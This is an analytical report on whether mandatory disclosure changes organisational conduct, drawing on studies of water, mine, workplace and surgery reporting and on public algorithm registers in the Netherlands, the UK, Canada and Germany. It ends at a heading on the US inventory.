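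In a later national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) used records on 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. They paired each supplier above a size threshold with a similar one below it, matching on features such as ownership, region, water source and past violations. Having to publish reduced health-related violations by about 0.039 per supplier per year, or about 33% of the average of 0.119 for such suppliers. The effect appeared immediately and lasted through 2001. Placebo tests that moved the rule's start to each year from 1994 to 1997 found no effect.

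The two studies differ on whether mailing matters. In Massachusetts, mailing distinguished the suppliers that improved. In the national data, the requirement to mail has no significant effect when Baker and colleagues test it alone, and a small additional one when they test all three methods of delivery together. Online posting shows the reverse pattern. Baker and colleagues conclude that disclosure itself probably matters more than its form. In the Yelp study, by contrast, a more prominent warning changed what readers did, though those readers were choosing where to eat, while the water customers could not choose their supplier.

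Researchers also disagree about why suppliers improved. In a commentary for the research institute Resources for the Future, Bennear and Olmstead favoured political pressure, since suppliers might expect complaints from customers who received bad news by post. They thought an internal explanation unlikely because suppliers already monitored their water and reported violations to the state, so compiling the same facts for customers taught them nothing new. The national study's results favour an internal explanation. Suppliers' response persisted, and it did not vary consistently with customers' income, race, education or politics, as it might have if pressure from customers were the cause. Baker and colleagues think operators most likely learned to run their systems better, though they had no data on what operators did.

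That would be a disciplining effect, but the national comparison doesn't support one well. The smallest suppliers, which served as the comparison group, also had to compile the report. If compiling it were enough to improve conduct, both groups should have improved, with little difference between them. Only the larger suppliers had to put the report in front of the public. Their managers may have worked harder because someone might read it, even if few people did, as the "telltale heart" effect predicts.

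The effect disappears in one version of the analysis that excludes suppliers with more than 10,000 customers, which suggests that larger suppliers account for much of it. States also correctly report only about three-quarters of health-related violations to the federal database. If the error rate varies with supplier size, it could bias the comparison.

Fewer violations also do not necessarily mean safer water. Earlier research had found suppliers taking samples in ways that avoided detecting violations, and Baker and colleagues could not test for this. They did check for a known trade-off. Chlorine kills microbes but creates by-products that may cause cancer, so a supplier could add more of it to avoid embarrassing reports of bacteria. Violations for by-products did not rise, but they were rare to begin with, and the by-products of some other disinfectants had no legal limit at the time.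 Because the studies counted violations, they provide evidence of how suppliers behaved but not of better health.

### Mine safety records that were already public

A US rule for mines, unlike most disclosure rules, put facts that were already public where more people would see them. Since 2000, the federal mine safety agency had published each mine's inspections, violations and injuries on its website. But the site had little traffic, and anyone who wanted to judge a mining company had to find all its mines and add up their records. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banking, that required mine owners registered with the US securities regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports. They also had to announce any "imminent danger" order within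 four business days.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compares mines belonging to the 151 registered companies with mines whose owners were not covered by the rule. After the rule, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% in the first group relative to the second, and injuries fell by about 13%. The injury figure matters because a drop in citations alone could mean that inspectors had become more lenient, as the restaurant inspectors apparently did. Inspectors could also have downgraded serious violations to types that companies did not have to report, but citations of those types did not rise.

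Coal mines under the rule produced less per hour worked, which added labour costs equal to about 0.9% of revenue. This makes it more likely that safety really improved, since changing only the paperwork would not have slowed production.

The disclosures seem to have had their effect through investors. When a company announced an imminent danger order, its share price fell by an average of 0.41%. Mutual funds, especially those that promised socially responsible investment, sold some of their holdings. Both reactions were stronger than when a safety citation appeared only on the agency's website.

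The main doubt is about timing, because the explosion that led to the rule also caused public outrage, and listed companies may be more sensitive to outrage than private ones. Christensen and colleagues tested this with a 2006 mine safety law, which followed similar disasters but applied to all mines. Registered and unregistered owners reacted similarly, so outrage is a less likely explanation, though still a possible one.

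### Naming violators and listing chemicals

A regulator can also publish the information itself. In 2009, the US workplace safety agency began to issue press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a set amount. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares what happened after penalties just above and just below that cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity design. Offences just either side of the cut-off should be much alike, so any sharp difference in what follows probably comes from the publicity.

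Johnson found that after the agency issued a press release about one employer's safety violations, other employers complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. He estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. His evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The design is strong, but the result concerns publicity for serious violations that inspectors had already established. An employer's own account of its conduct, written for a register, might not deter anyone.

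Fracking is a harder test because the harm spreads through rivers and is difficult to trace to one company. Operators inject water, sand and chemicals underground to release oil and gas, and many US states began requiring them to disclose their wells and the contents of the fluid. *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2023) compares water quality before and after these rules, using differences in when states adopted them. Concentrations of salts typical of fracking fell after the rules took effect. Operators also polluted less per unit of production, used fewer toxic chemicals and had fewer spills. The paper attributes much of the change to public pressure, which disclosure made possible.

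Because the researchers measured the rivers themselves, fracking operators could not have produced the result by changing what they reported. But states chose when to act, and a state that required disclosure may also have been paying more attention to fracking in other ways. River samples also cannot show which operators improved.

### Report cards and gaming by selection

An organisation can improve its published results by changing whom it serves. Some US states have published each hospital's death rate for heart surgery. Suppose a hospital operates on 100 low-risk patients, of whom 2% die, and 50 high-risk patients, of whom 10% die. Its death rate is 4.7% (7 of 150). If it turns away 40 of the high-risk patients, the rate falls to 2.7% (3 of 110). Its surgeons are no better, and those 40 patients have to go elsewhere or do without surgery.

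Publishers of report cards try to prevent this by adjusting death rates for how ill patients are. But doctors can see signs of risk that the adjustment leaves out, so they can still gain by avoiding patients who look worse than their records suggest.

Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used national data on elderly patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme, to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards, with changes elsewhere. The cards led hospitals and surgeons to select which patients they treated, and also improved the match between patients and hospitals. Spending on care rose and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients. They concluded that the cards had reduced patients' welfare, at least in the short run. Their data could not show whether providers and patients adapted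 later.

Weil and colleagues cite this work in warning more broadly that a hospital that has to report some aspects of safety but not others may take more risks with whatever stays unreported. Phillip Leslie, discussing his own restaurant study, similarly doubted that a single grade would work for health insurers, because customers want different things from them and insurers might pursue the best grade even if its criteria were poor (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

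Gaming by selection could also happen with AI disclosure. An agency that has to publish the error rate of its fraud score could keep difficult cases out of the score and give them to caseworkers. The published rate would fall, although the agency made as many mistakes as before. Researchers who looked only at the published rate would count this as an improvement.

### The conditions under which conduct changed

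*Mandatory CSR and sustainability reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2021) reviews research from several fields on the likely economic effects of making companies report on their social and environmental performance. It does not pool the findings into an estimate of how much disclosure changes conduct. For the cases in this section, the table below sets out four conditions that might explain why organisations responded: a measurable outcome, a score that allowed comparison, an audience able to penalise them, and a check by outsiders.

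| Case | Measurable outcome | Comparable score | Audience able to impose a cost | Outside verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | Hygiene violations | Yes, a letter grade | Diners | County inspectors, who were probably lenient near the A grade | Scores and A-grade revenue rose; the health gain is disputed |
| Drinking-water reports | Contaminants and violations | Partly, a list of violations against common limits | Voters, but customers could not switch | Partial, because suppliers tested their own water | Violations fell by about a third nationally; the reason is disputed |
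| Mine safety records | Citations and injuries | Yes, counts in a standard form | Investors | Federal inspectors | Citations and injuries fell; so did productivity |
| Workplace safety press releases | Violations and penalties | No, the agency named single offenders | Workers | Federal inspectors | Other employers complied better |
| Fracking disclosure | Salts in rivers, which researchers measured separately | No | The public and campaigners | Partial | Water quality improved |
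| Heart surgery report cards | Deaths after surgery | Yes, adjusted death rates | Patients and the doctors who refer them | State health agencies, using hospitals' data | Hospitals selected patients; outcomes worsened for the sickest |

Six cases are too few to show which conditions are necessary. Researchers also noticed these cases partly because something seemed to happen, so rules that had no effect are probably missing. Still, employers and fracking operators in the table responded without a comparable score, so one does not seem essential. Such a score may even be a risk, since the clearest case of gaming involved the most precise score. Heart surgery reporting meets all four conditions, at least on paper, and still went wrong, so the conditions may explain why organisations respond without ensuring that they respond well.

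Almost all these rules also supplemented legal standards that restaurants, water suppliers, mines and other workplaces already had to meet, and that regulators could enforce with fines or closures. Bennear and Olmstead write that disclosure about water "complements, but does not supplant" existing controls. A published violation mattered because the law had already defined it as one. A city that describes its welfare algorithm in a register often has no equivalent limit on how many people the algorithm may wrongly flag, so readers have to judge for themselves whether the entry contains bad news.

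## What the Amsterdam, Helsinki and Dutch registers contain

Readers of an AI register have to judge a deployer by its own description of its systems. How much readers can learn depends on the form officials fill in and which systems they choose to enter.

### One entry, field by field

Amsterdam's entries follow the Publication Standard, a form the Dutch interior ministry issues for the national register. Peljto and colleagues list its four parts: general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. The entry for Smart Check, the welfare risk score that Amsterdam dropped after a pilot, shows what these parts contain.

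The general information gives the system's name, the responsible body and whether the system is still in use.

Under "responsible use", officials explain what the system is for and how they guard against harm. For Smart Check, the safeguards were employee review and impact assessments. The form also has fields for risks, the legal basis, and considerations, where officials should weigh the system's drawbacks against its benefits. Das and Guha compared government registers around the world and found a field for risks only in the Dutch and US registers, and a field for the legal basis only in the Dutch and French ones.

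"Functioning" covers the data, such as Smart Check's 15 inputs, and the technique. Officials must also state whether an algorithm is self-learning, meaning it keeps adjusting itself as new data arrive. The metadata describe the entry itself, and each entry shows the date of its last change.

The Dutch form lacks separate fields for some things a welfare applicant might want to know. A risk score learns from past cases, so it can pick up the habits of the caseworkers who decided them. The form has a single free-text field for data, which does not separate training cases from the facts used to score a new applicant. By Das and Guha's count, it also lacks fields for how to appeal and for outside evaluations. Officials could mention a failed test under another heading, but nothing on the form prompts them to. That may be one reason the results of the Smart Check pilot never appeared in the entry.

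Nine cities in the Eurocities network developed a more demanding shared standard, with a required field for training data, an optional one for biases in the data, and a place to explain how people can object. Participation is voluntary, and Peljto and colleagues point out that nobody enforces the required fields.

The date of the last change does not reliably show whether an entry is current, because officials can edit an entry and leave outdated claims in it, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. The register's public statistics give the number of entries and organisations, but not how often officials revise entries.

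### What the two cities listed

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched their registers on 28 September 2020 with only a few entries each. The Next Web (2020) reported that Helsinki's listed four chatbots and a system that managed the city library's collection. Amsterdam's included an automated parking control system, a tool that analysed residents' reports of problems in public spaces, and an algorithm that estimated the probability that a home was an illegal holiday rental. Both cities planned to add more that autumn.

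More than two years later, the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers each had seven entries. Wray (2022) reports in *Cities confront the challenges of algorithm transparency* that Helsinki's entries were still mostly chatbots and library services. Amsterdam had added more sensitive systems, including one to detect poverty early and one to support a personalised approach to reducing serious crime.

Douwe Schmidt, a data ethicist at the city of Amsterdam, told Wray that filling the register was "the real hard part". He said the city had many hidden algorithms, where staff had long ago turned rules into code that now made decisions, and that finding and explaining them took a lot of people's time. His account suggests that in 2022 the city did not know about all the algorithms it was running. The register's seven entries were far from a complete list.

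On 1 January 2025 Amsterdam merged its register into the national one, which saved the city management costs. By June 2026 it had 69 entries there, the most of any municipality. Its list therefore grew almost tenfold in three and a half years, but much of the increase probably came from the search Schmidt described for existing algorithms.

Comparing the cities is just as difficult, because Helsinki's register covers only AI while Amsterdam's covers algorithms more broadly. The definition greatly affects how many systems a register lists. Martha Norrick, then New York City's chief analytics officer, said at the webinar where Schmidt spoke that she did not want a rule that would make officials disclose sorting a spreadsheet by column as an algorithm.

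### The "ethics theatre" criticism

Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen made the best-known criticism of the registers. They argued that Amsterdam and Helsinki had listed "largely uncontentious bureaucratic municipal uses of AI" and left out areas such as welfare-fraud detection and predictive policing, in which police use data to forecast crime. As Peljto and colleagues summarise the argument, the choice of what to include is itself political, and a register of harmless systems can give a false sense of oversight, which Cath and Jansen called "ethics theater".

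They were replying to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had presented the two registers in 2020 as an example to learn from. They objected partly to that academic enthusiasm, because if scholars praise a register for existing, a city gets credit for openness before it has disclosed anything difficult.

The cities replied that the registers were unfinished. Schmidt said Amsterdam had deliberately released a beta version so that academics and campaigners could point out what was missing. He described a "mutual stranglehold" in which public bodies fear criticism and share only what they are sure of, while researchers complain that they see only finished work. Releasing an incomplete register was meant to break that pattern. Mikko Rusama, Helsinki's chief digital officer, said his city's list was short because it had few uses of AI, since EU privacy law strictly limits the use of data in sensitive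 cases.

Amsterdam's later entries address part of the criticism. The poverty and crime systems appeared by the end of 2022, and the city later registered Smart Check, which is close to the kind of system Cath and Jansen had noticed was missing. Some of the omissions are police software, which a city's register would not normally cover because the Dutch and Finnish police are national forces.

But the criticism was also about who decides what to disclose, and that part still holds. The body that uses a system usually writes its own entry, and nobody has to check it independently. Rusama may well have been right that Helsinki had little to disclose, but a resident could not have confirmed that from the register.

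The Dutch standard allows but does not require officials to register a system before they use it. Smart Check's entry appeared only around the time the pilot began, so a resident who relied on the register would have learned of the system too late to influence its design.

### The national register grows

The Dutch national register grew from 675 entries on 1 January 2025 to 1,450 on 5 June 2026, according to a letter from the interior ministry and the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The ministry wants 1,600 by the end of 2026.

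The dashboard also lists 513 affiliated organisations, but an organisation counts as affiliated once it joins, even if it has published nothing. The June figures include 89 such municipalities, so the 1,450 entries come from far fewer than 513 organisations.

The register sorts entries into three categories.

| Publication category, June 2026 | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI system | 41 | 3% |
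| Impactful algorithm | 653 | 45% |
| Other algorithm | 757 | 52% |

Many of these systems are not what most people would call AI. One entry in the Algorithm Register, from the Dutch health inspectorate, describes a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no rules that helps it decide which new healthcare providers to look at first. The inspectorate reasonably classes it as impactful, since the rules affect which providers it asks for more information. A register limited to AI might have left it out. Still, more than half the entries are neither high-risk nor impactful, and a target for the total number of entries gives an organisation as much credit for registering a minor tool as for a fraud score.

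Nobody knows how many entries a complete register would have. Open State (2024), a Dutch group that campaigns for open government, estimated that after two years public bodies had published only 2% of the government's impactful algorithms. That estimate implies a total of well over 10,000, and it depends on a guess about how many systems were unlisted. Even if the true total were a fifth of Open State's figure, the register would have held only about a tenth of it. Open State also found that ministries, not counting agencies and local bodies, had contributed just 4% of the entries.

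### How many municipalities have published

In *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (July 2025), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, complained that most government organisations were falling short on algorithm registration. More than half of municipalities and more than three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered nothing. Only 5% of the entries had a fundamental rights assessment, which examines how a system could affect rights such as privacy and equal treatment.

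The register's own map of municipalities gives a better picture eleven months later.

| Municipalities, 5 June 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as having published | 195 | 57% |
| Affiliated, nothing published | 89 | 26% |
| Not affiliated | 58 | 17% |
| Total | 342 | 100% |

One of the 195, Drimmelen, has no entries despite its label. That leaves 148 municipalities, or 43%, with nothing in the register.

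Both findings can be true if enough municipalities published for the first time in between, which is plausible because the register gained more than 400 entries from July 2025 to June 2026. The authority's figures may also have been somewhat old. Peljto and colleagues attribute the same two figures, more than half of municipalities and 5% of entries, to a 2024 study by the researcher Nieuwenhuizen. If the authority used that study, or data from the same period, the share of municipalities with nothing registered may already have fallen by the time of its press release. Either way, "more than half" was out of date by the middle of 2026.

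A municipality counts as having published once it has a single entry, and 40 had exactly one. Only twelve had ten or more. Size does not explain the differences well. Asten, a small municipality near Eindhoven, had 13 entries, while Eindhoven had six, Breda two and Maastricht none. Eindhoven surely runs more software than Asten, so the difference more likely reflects whether somebody in the town hall took on the job of registering.

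Other kinds of public body vary even more. Eleven of the twelve provinces had published, but only six of the 25 safety regions, which coordinate fire and disaster services, and two of the 25 regional public health services had. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that smaller organisations often lag behind because they have little capacity for managing new technology, an explanation that fits the health services better than Maastricht.

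### No legal duty yet

The data protection authority wanted parliament to make registration compulsory for government organisations, and argued that the EU's coming database of high-risk AI would not be an adequate substitute. Providers enter products in that database before they sell them or put them into use, whereas an algorithm register lists the algorithms each organisation uses. Simple decision rules that award or recover benefits can also do great harm without meeting the definition of AI.

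In September 2025 the state secretary at the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) declined to introduce a legal duty, writing to parliament that it was not appropriate "at this moment (yet)". He pointed to the rising number of entries, growing awareness among officials, and plans for standards that independent auditors could check. Officials had also warned that a law would slow things down, take a lot of time and money, and require expensive supervision.

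As of December 2026, no Dutch law requires public bodies to fill the register. The existing promises cover only central government, and municipalities have no deadline. Departments undertook to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. A joint letter, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), sets a deadline of the end of 2026 for central government to register its algorithms for selecting people by risk. It adds that officials may withhold some details, such as selection criteria that fraudsters could exploit.

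Exempting selection criteria from disclosure is reasonable in principle, since publishing the warning signs would help people avoid triggering them. But the exemption applies to the systems critics most want to examine, and the organisation using the algorithm makes the first judgement about what would help fraudsters. Amsterdam published all 15 inputs of its welfare score, so secrecy is not always necessary.

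When registration is voluntary, a register can omit algorithms that agencies are using, including ones that auditors have criticised. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits office, Dienst Toeslagen, has used an algorithm called *Persoonlijk begeleiden* ("personal guidance") to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, and the algorithm had identified most of them. In May 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit found serious flaws in the algorithm and worried that colleagues who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. On 5 December 2026 the office was still using the algorithm and had not registered it, according to a de Volkskrant report summarised in Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

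The omission is striking given the office's history. The register exists largely because of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Auditors, rather than the register, revealed the new algorithm's problems, though the algorithm has a helpful purpose and the office may yet meet the government's deadline.

The digital rights group Bits of Freedom used freedom-of-information requests to ask the ten largest Dutch municipalities for existing documents about how they managed their algorithms. Only Nijmegen replied within the legal limit of four weeks. Amsterdam, Utrecht and Groningen also supplied documents, but late. According to the group's study, *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities*, published in December 2025, the documents showed that councils could not always justify their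 use of an algorithm and often applied the most complex and invasive ones to vulnerable groups, including benefit recipients and teenagers.

Nijmegen, the only municipality to answer on time, had four register entries in June 2026. The Hague had 43 and Rotterdam 28, but neither was among the four municipalities that supplied documents. Having many entries therefore does not guarantee that a city can quickly produce the documents behind them. Ten municipalities are a small sample, and a late reply can have many causes, such as an overworked legal department. Bits of Freedom and the data protection authority both want registration of high-impact algorithms to become compulsory.

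### What auditors found in the entries

At the state secretary's request, the Auditdienst Rijk, the central government's internal audit service, tested the quality of 37 entries from ten central-government organisations. It published its findings in October 2026, and Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises them.

Officials almost always filled in the administrative fields correctly, but the substantive fields mostly did not follow the Publication Standard. Under "considerations", officials listed almost only advantages. The impact assessment field was empty in two-thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not understand a third of the entries at all.

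The impact-assessment field can hold any kind of assessment, including the data protection assessment that privacy law often requires, which the health inspectorate lists for its decision tree. The data protection authority's 5% covers only fundamental rights assessments, which are rarer, so it does not conflict with the number of empty fields.

Purchased software was a particular weakness. Five of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and two of those interviewed called this a blind spot. It was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register a system. This is a serious gap for a register of deployers because many public bodies, especially municipalities, buy their software.

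These findings, and the counts of entries and municipalities, cover whether organisations filed entries and what those entries contain. They do not show whether having to describe its algorithms led an organisation to test them better, redesign them or withdraw them. Neither the auditors nor the data protection authority compared practice before and after registration.

A second study by the audit service looked more directly at behaviour, examining how eight organisations used the Algoritmekader, a government framework of rules and advice for managing algorithms. Six had barely known of the framework beforehand. Only three could largely show that their algorithm complied with data protection law, and only two algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. The register had existed for several years by then, so it had evidently not led to good management everywhere. But the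 study had no comparison group, and the eight might have managed their algorithms worse without the register.

Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights and ethics team, argues in Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026) that openness about how an algorithm works pushes an organisation to stay critical of it. Her view is informed, but she runs part of the work she is assessing, and the register entries cannot confirm it.

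### Fields nobody asked for and fields left blank

The Dutch register lacks training data because the form has no separate field for them, and it often lacks impact assessments because officials leave the field empty. Das and Guha, who make this distinction across 8,368 records from national and international sources covering 72 countries, call the first kind of gap a "structural omission" and the second a "reporting omission".

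The study reduced the many forms to 23 comparable fields. Every register recorded a system's name and the organisation responsible, and most recorded the type of technology, a description and the stage of development. Fields that would help someone challenge a decision were much rarer. Only the US register had a field for appeals, and only the US and French registers had one for external evaluation.

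Average completion rates, measured only across the fields each form included, ranged from 54.9% in the US to 100% in Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore. But the US inventory included 21 of the 23 fields, while Argentina's included five. By a rough calculation, a US record had about 11.5 completed fields (21 × 0.549), more than twice as many as an Argentine record's five.

The causes also call for different remedies. A government can correct a structural omission by redesigning the form. To correct a reporting omission, it needs someone to check the entries and send back incomplete ones, or a rule that officials must explain each blank, because adding fields alone may only produce more blanks.

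Records in the Dutch register were on average about 84% complete, and its form is broad. Yet the Auditdienst Rijk found that the substantive fields mostly fell short of the standard. Das and Guha counted a field as complete if it contained any reported value, so a list of advantages under "considerations" counts as complete. Their completion rate therefore doesn't measure whether the entries were accurate or useful. Judging that takes a reader who knows the standard and preferably the system too.

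Das and Guha also checked the Dutch register against the European catalogue that had little overlap with the UK's records. They could confirm only nine of the catalogue's 168 Dutch records among the 1,507 in the national register. Officials may describe the same system under different names, and the catalogue contains many pilots, while 91% of the Dutch register's records concern systems in operation. Das and Guha therefore do not treat an unmatched record as proof that a system is missing. Still, the overlap can be much higher, as in Norway, where they could match 48 of the catalogue's 65 records to the national inventory.

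### Canada and Germany

Canada's first federal AI register, published in November 2025, has similar gaps, although researchers judged it by different standards. It lists 409 systems from 42 departments and agencies. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) coded every entry for what it disclosed about the people, procedures and algorithms involved. They found 86% of the systems served internal purposes, mainly efficiency. The entries described technical capabilities but regularly left out the judgement and training staff need to use a system, and how staff deal with its uncertainty. For example, a reader might learn that a tool sorts applications but not whether an official can overrule it.

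The high share of internal tools fits Cath and Jansen's complaint about harmless listings, but it may also be accurate, since governments use a lot of software for routine office work. The register alone cannot show which explanation is right. Canada also requires departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems before using them, so the register is not the only control on these systems.

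Germany has no federal AI register. Peljto and colleagues assessed the two main platforms that publish information about AI there, the *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* ("marketplace of AI possibilities") and the *Plattform Lernende Systeme* ("learning systems platform"), using a checklist based on Lorenz's proposal for a national register. They found several gaps, especially in the documentation of training data and in risk assessments. The checklist is a strict test for these platforms, because neither works as a full transparency register and organisations do not have to report to them. Lorenz had also found the same application on more than one German platform under different names or with conflicting descriptions, so even a count of the listed systems would be unreliable.

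## What happened when registration became compulsory: the UK, the US and China

Dutch public bodies are not legally required to list their algorithms in the national register, but registration is compulsory, at least on paper, for British government departments, American federal agencies and Chinese companies that offer AI services to the public. Their registers give before-and-after evidence of what a binding duty adds. This evidence is weaker than the studies of water suppliers and mines, because nobody has compared the deployers under these duties with a similar exempt group. AI use also spread quickly over the same years, regardless of reporting duties.

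### The British standard and its scope test

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard consists of a template, which officials fill in for each tool, and a public website that holds the finished records. The template has two tiers. Tier 1 is a single sheet that describes in plain terms what the tool does and why the public body uses it. Tier 2 has eight more sheets, which cover subjects including the tool's technical design, data, risks and purchase. According to the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency template* (2021), Tier 2 is for specialists such as journalists, academic researchers and civil society groups, and for other public bodies that want to learn from their peers.

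The split into two tiers reflects what members of the public told the government while it was developing the standard. They were unlikely to look up the records themselves but wanted experts to be able to examine them on their behalf, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*. During the pilot, officials published only Tier 1 and planned to share Tier 2 on request. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), which compares the British and Chinese registers, notes that both tiers now go online by default. The government's May 2025 template also separates the data used to develop a model from the data it processes in use, which the Dutch form does not.

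The duty covers tools that interact directly with the public and tools that significantly influence a decision with public effect. The UK government defines both significant influence and public effect broadly. A tool can have significant influence even if it only scores or sorts cases for an official to decide, and a decision has public effect if, for example, it affects someone's eligibility for a programme. The duty does not cover a tool that forecasts overall demand for a service, because the forecast informs policy rather than a decision about an individual.

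The same software can be in scope for one use and out of scope for another. A program that turns handwriting into text is out of scope when archivists use it on old documents, but in scope when a department uses it on paper application forms, because it might misread some applicants' handwriting and harm their chances. A chatbot that answers the public needs a record, but a similar one for a department's own IT support does not. Nor does Microsoft Copilot, an AI office assistant, when civil servants use it to summarise their meetings.

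Departments decide for themselves whether a system falls under a disclosure duty, and some of these decisions are hard. For example, a tool that rates how complex a case is and picks a caseworker accordingly needs a record only if the department finds that this could affect decisions. An official who would rather not write a record has some room to conclude that it could not.

When a department stops using a registered tool, it must mark the record "Retired". If departments did so reliably, the register would be one of the few public sources on withdrawn systems. The duty covers all ministerial and non-ministerial departments, and the arm's-length bodies (public organisations that run with some independence from ministers) that serve the public directly.

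The government modelled the exemptions on freedom of information law. Officials imagine that somebody has requested a complete record under the Freedom of Information Act. If they would release the whole record, they publish it. If they would black out parts, they remove those parts or describe them more generally, and can write "EXEMPT: National security" in the field. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing.

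The government expects this last case to be rare, and it warns departments not to apply the exemption for commercial secrets too broadly. It thinks suppliers that want to sell to the public sector should accept this degree of openness. But a tool that a department withholds entirely does not appear on the website, so an exemption is another possible reason for a missing record.

### From six records to 125

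In May 2025 the UK government reported that it had added 53 records to its register over the previous twelve months, bringing the total to 59. The register therefore held only about six in May 2024, two and a half years after its launch and three months after the mandate.

| Date | Published records | Stage of the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 6 | Three months after the mandate |
| April 2025 | 55 | Four months after the government published its scope policy |
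| May 2025 | 59 | Departments still mapping their tools |
| April 2026 | 125 | After the deadline for departments |

The April 2025 figure comes from Think Digital Partners' *Lifting the veil* (2025), a report on a government AI event. The April 2026 figure comes from *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI site.

Announcing the UK mandate did little by itself. PublicTechnology, a news site that covers government IT, reported in February 2025 that departments had published almost 30 records in the previous two months. Those records came soon after the scope policy of December 2024, which set out the bodies and tools that the duty covered. Elena Hess-Rheingans, whose job at the Government Digital Service, which runs the register, was to help departments adopt the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that teams do not file at once "just because something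 is agreed in a meeting". Her team worked through the government in phases, starting with 17 large departments, and asked each to list its tools, decide which were in scope and write the records.

Compulsion does not explain all of the rise in records. Of 36 records that the government described as recent in May 2025, ten came from local councils and devolved administrations, which had no duty to publish. The voluntary Dutch register more than doubled between January 2025 and June 2026. But the British register had barely grown for more than two years before it gained about 50 records in a single year, mostly from bodies under the duty. This is good evidence that the rollout increased filing, though the data cannot separate the effect of the duty's legal status from that of the practical help that came with it.

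The compulsory British register is less than a tenth the size of the voluntary Dutch one. Much of the gap is probably because the Dutch register includes municipalities and many simple decision rules, while about 10% of the British records describe rule-based systems. Some British records go beyond what is required, such as the science and technology department's entry for a chatbot that answers its own staff's HR questions.

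By the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified, which met a government target. The target covered only tools identified by March 2025, so it missed any that departments overlooked or acquired later, and a careless search would have made it easier to meet. It also left out arm's-length bodies, which include the prison and probation service. The campaign to help those bodies list their tools began only in July 2025. The Government Digital Service's public roadmap therefore overstates the result when it describes it as "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms.

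Ministers nevertheless rely on the standard for more than it covers. When an MP asked in early 2026 whether the government kept or planned a register of its AI systems, the minister Ian Murray pointed to the standard (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). But the standard leaves out internal tools, so Parliament cannot learn from it how much AI the government uses.

### What happens to a department that does not file

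The closest thing to a sanction is a requirement in the spending rules. In February 2025 the government added the standard to the commitments that departments must address when they seek approval for digital projects. Under the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), teams whose spending requests are rated high for risk and importance must explain how they are meeting the duty. Failing to meet it "will not lead to an automatic rejection", but the team must give its reasons.

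This check is well timed, because changing a system costs a department least before it has committed the money. But the check probably misses many tools. According to PublicTechnology, a digital service counts as high-risk on cost if it will cost more than £50 million to build and run. Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare score, almost certainly cost far less, and off-the-shelf scoring tools usually would too, so the check would miss tools like these unless the approvers rated them high-risk for another reason.

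Otherwise the system depends on departments' own discipline. Each department names a senior official who answers for the accuracy of its records. According to Pi and colleagues, the duty to register rests on administrative policy, not statute, no outside body verifies the records, and a department that fails to register a tool can keep using it without formal consequences. A House of Lords committee had already concluded in 2022 that a reliable register would need regular reviews of its entries and some penalty for missing or incomplete ones.

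Without such reviews, records can go out of date. In 2022 two English police forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley, registered a planned tool for grading the risk of further domestic abuse. The record is detailed and lists 46 risk factors, but instead of an impact assessment it has a promise to supply one before the tool goes into use. As of 2025, the forces had not updated the record, and only other sources revealed that they had put the project on hold. The forces filed voluntarily, so they did not breach the mandate. But departments' records can go out of date in the same way, because each department decides which changes are substantial enough to report, and no deadline applies.

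Public trust is one of the government's stated aims. According to the roadmap, the Government Digital Service analysed published records in March 2026 to find out how well they increased public understanding of, and trust in, the government's use of algorithms. The roadmap covers the evaluation in two sentences and gives no findings, only that it provided "insights" for future reporting. An analysis of records could show whether they are clear and complete, but measuring trust would require asking people, ideally some who had read the records and some who had not.

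Gavin Freeguard of Connected by Data, a British campaign group, welcomes the standard but told the Open Government Partnership that it is "not sufficient" for earning trust. He wants politicians to explain how they expect particular tools to solve particular problems, and to ask communities what limits they would set. Trust is a poor measure of how deployers behave, because a well-written record could win trust for a badly tested tool.

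### The American inventory and its changing form

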